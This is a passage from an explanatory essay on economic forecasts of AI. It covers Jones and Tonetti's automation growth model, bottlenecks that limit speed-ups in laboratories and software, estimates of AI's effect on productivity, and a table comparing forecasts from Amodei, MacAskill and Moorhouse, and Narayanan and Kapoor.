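Jones and Tonetti mainly use 0.3, and they give 18% where the table has 19%. At 0.5, the formula becomes 1 / (1 − s), which is also the limit on the ten-month project. Thinking took 60% of that project's time, so s was 0.6 and the largest possible gain was 2.5-fold.

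These results are surprisingly small, partly because the calculation holds the rest of the economy fixed. Some of the people whose jobs AI took over could move into nursing or building and increase output there. AI could also make discoveries that improve the remaining tasks. The results also depend heavily on σ, since raising it from 0.3 to 0.75 makes the gain from automating half of all labour more than twelve times as large.

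### When the last tasks disappear

Jones and Tonetti's full model includes discovery. In it, automation helps people produce ideas, and those ideas lead to better machines and more automation. Jones and Tonetti run the model under two assumptions about how fast machines improve.

If machines improve at the same rate as in American business since 1950, growth rises only from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, incomes are 13% higher than they would have been with steady growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people. (No real economy can have infinite income, so this just means that growth keeps accelerating beyond anything the model can describe.)

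The slow version is closer to the fast one than it seems. The long-run result depends on a number, Φ, which measures how strongly ideas and automation reinforce each other. If Φ is below 1, growth eventually settles at

long-run growth = Φn / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth, set at 1% a year. In the slow version Φ is 0.95, which gives 19% a year, although the economy would take a very long time to approach that rate. If Φ were 0.90, long-run growth would be 9%, and if it were 1 or more, growth would accelerate without limit. So a small error in Φ changes the distant future completely, though it should matter much less for the next few decades.

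The data are not good enough to rule out such an error. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks businesses had automated since 1950, an approach they call a "heroic measurement". They estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks they do. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's figure, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

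Both sides agree that growth could explode once machines can do everything. Jones and Tonetti think people will keep some tasks for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If people always had to do 5% of tasks, infinite productivity in the other 95% would raise output only 3.6-fold at their preferred elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ). MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that today's general-purpose robots are about as dexterous as a very drunk person, but they expect AI to design much better ones, which could build more robots, factories and power stations.

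Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to how seriously they take weak links. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects automation to happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine, and therefore forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

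MacAskill and Moorhouse also measure progress differently, as an average across fields. They argue that there could be a century of progress in a decade even if medicine and particle physics made none, as long as mathematics, computer science and similar fields advanced enough. By this measure, AI's recent proofs already count as some progress. But advances in mathematics that raise the average do very little for a patient with cancer. On the weak-links view, people's standard of living depends most on the areas that improve least.

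### Bottlenecks in laboratories and software

If AI speeds up only the thinking, work will pile up at the slower steps. For example, a laboratory that can test ten hypotheses a month will still test only ten if AI helps its staff propose fifteen instead of ten. The backlog of untested hypotheses will grow by five a month, though the laboratory may still benefit because it can choose the best ten to test.

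Software projects can have bottlenecks too, even though they have no cells to grow or patients to recruit. If coding takes a third of a project's time and becomes three times faster, but nothing else speeds up, the whole project becomes only about 1.3 times faster. The other two thirds might include deciding what to build, testing it and getting colleagues to approve it. AI could take over much of this work too, which would speed up the project further. Finding users for the extra programs may be harder, since people have limited time to try new ones.

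AI's results in drug development so far are mostly from the early stages, and Isomorphic Labs' first drugs had still not reached clinical trials by November 2026. This is too little evidence to show whether AI will produce drugs with effects large enough to make trials quick, as Amodei hopes.

### The effect on productivity

Economists also disagree about AI's effect on the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti cite two estimates from 2024, before AI could do much of the work it does now. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade, which would add about 1% to productivity after ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate 0.7 points a year, which would add about 7%.

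In a review, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) conclude that the effect of generative AI on labour productivity is still uncertain. They explain that many inventions raise growth only until everyone who wants them has them. The effects last longer for general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, and for inventions that make research more productive, such as the microscope. If AI is both kinds of invention, its effects could keep growing for a long time, and small gains in its first few years would be a poor guide to the eventual total.

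Weak productivity figures would also be compatible with Amodei's forecast, because his 5 to 10 years begin only when powerful AI exists. Today's models meet some of his conditions for it, such as being able to prove unsolved theorems and run in very large numbers. But he also requires them to surpass the best people across most fields, and the tests of open-ended research suggest that they don't yet.

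### Forecasts for the next few years

Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. By early 2026 he thought it was one or two years away, according to Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*. MacAskill said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. In Forethought's summary of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, he and Moorhouse say the acceleration "may well begin before the decade is out".

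Narayanan and Kapoor expected the world of 2027 to be "pretty much like the world in 2025". They declined to describe 2035 or 2045 because they thought the outcome would depend too much on what people and institutions decide.

| Forecast | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Amodei | Powerful AI by about 2027 or 2028, then 50 to 100 years of biology in 5 to 10 years |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | A century of technological progress in a decade, perhaps starting before 2030 |
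| Bayesian Investor | Economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast version | Growth of about 6% a year in 2030 and nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow version | Growth of 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Little visible change by 2027, and large effects over decades |

The views on the late 2020s are closer than the table suggests. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*. Both groups expected that in 2029 AI might still fail at routine tasks and be unsuitable where errors are unacceptable, even though its economic impact could be comparable to that of the internet.
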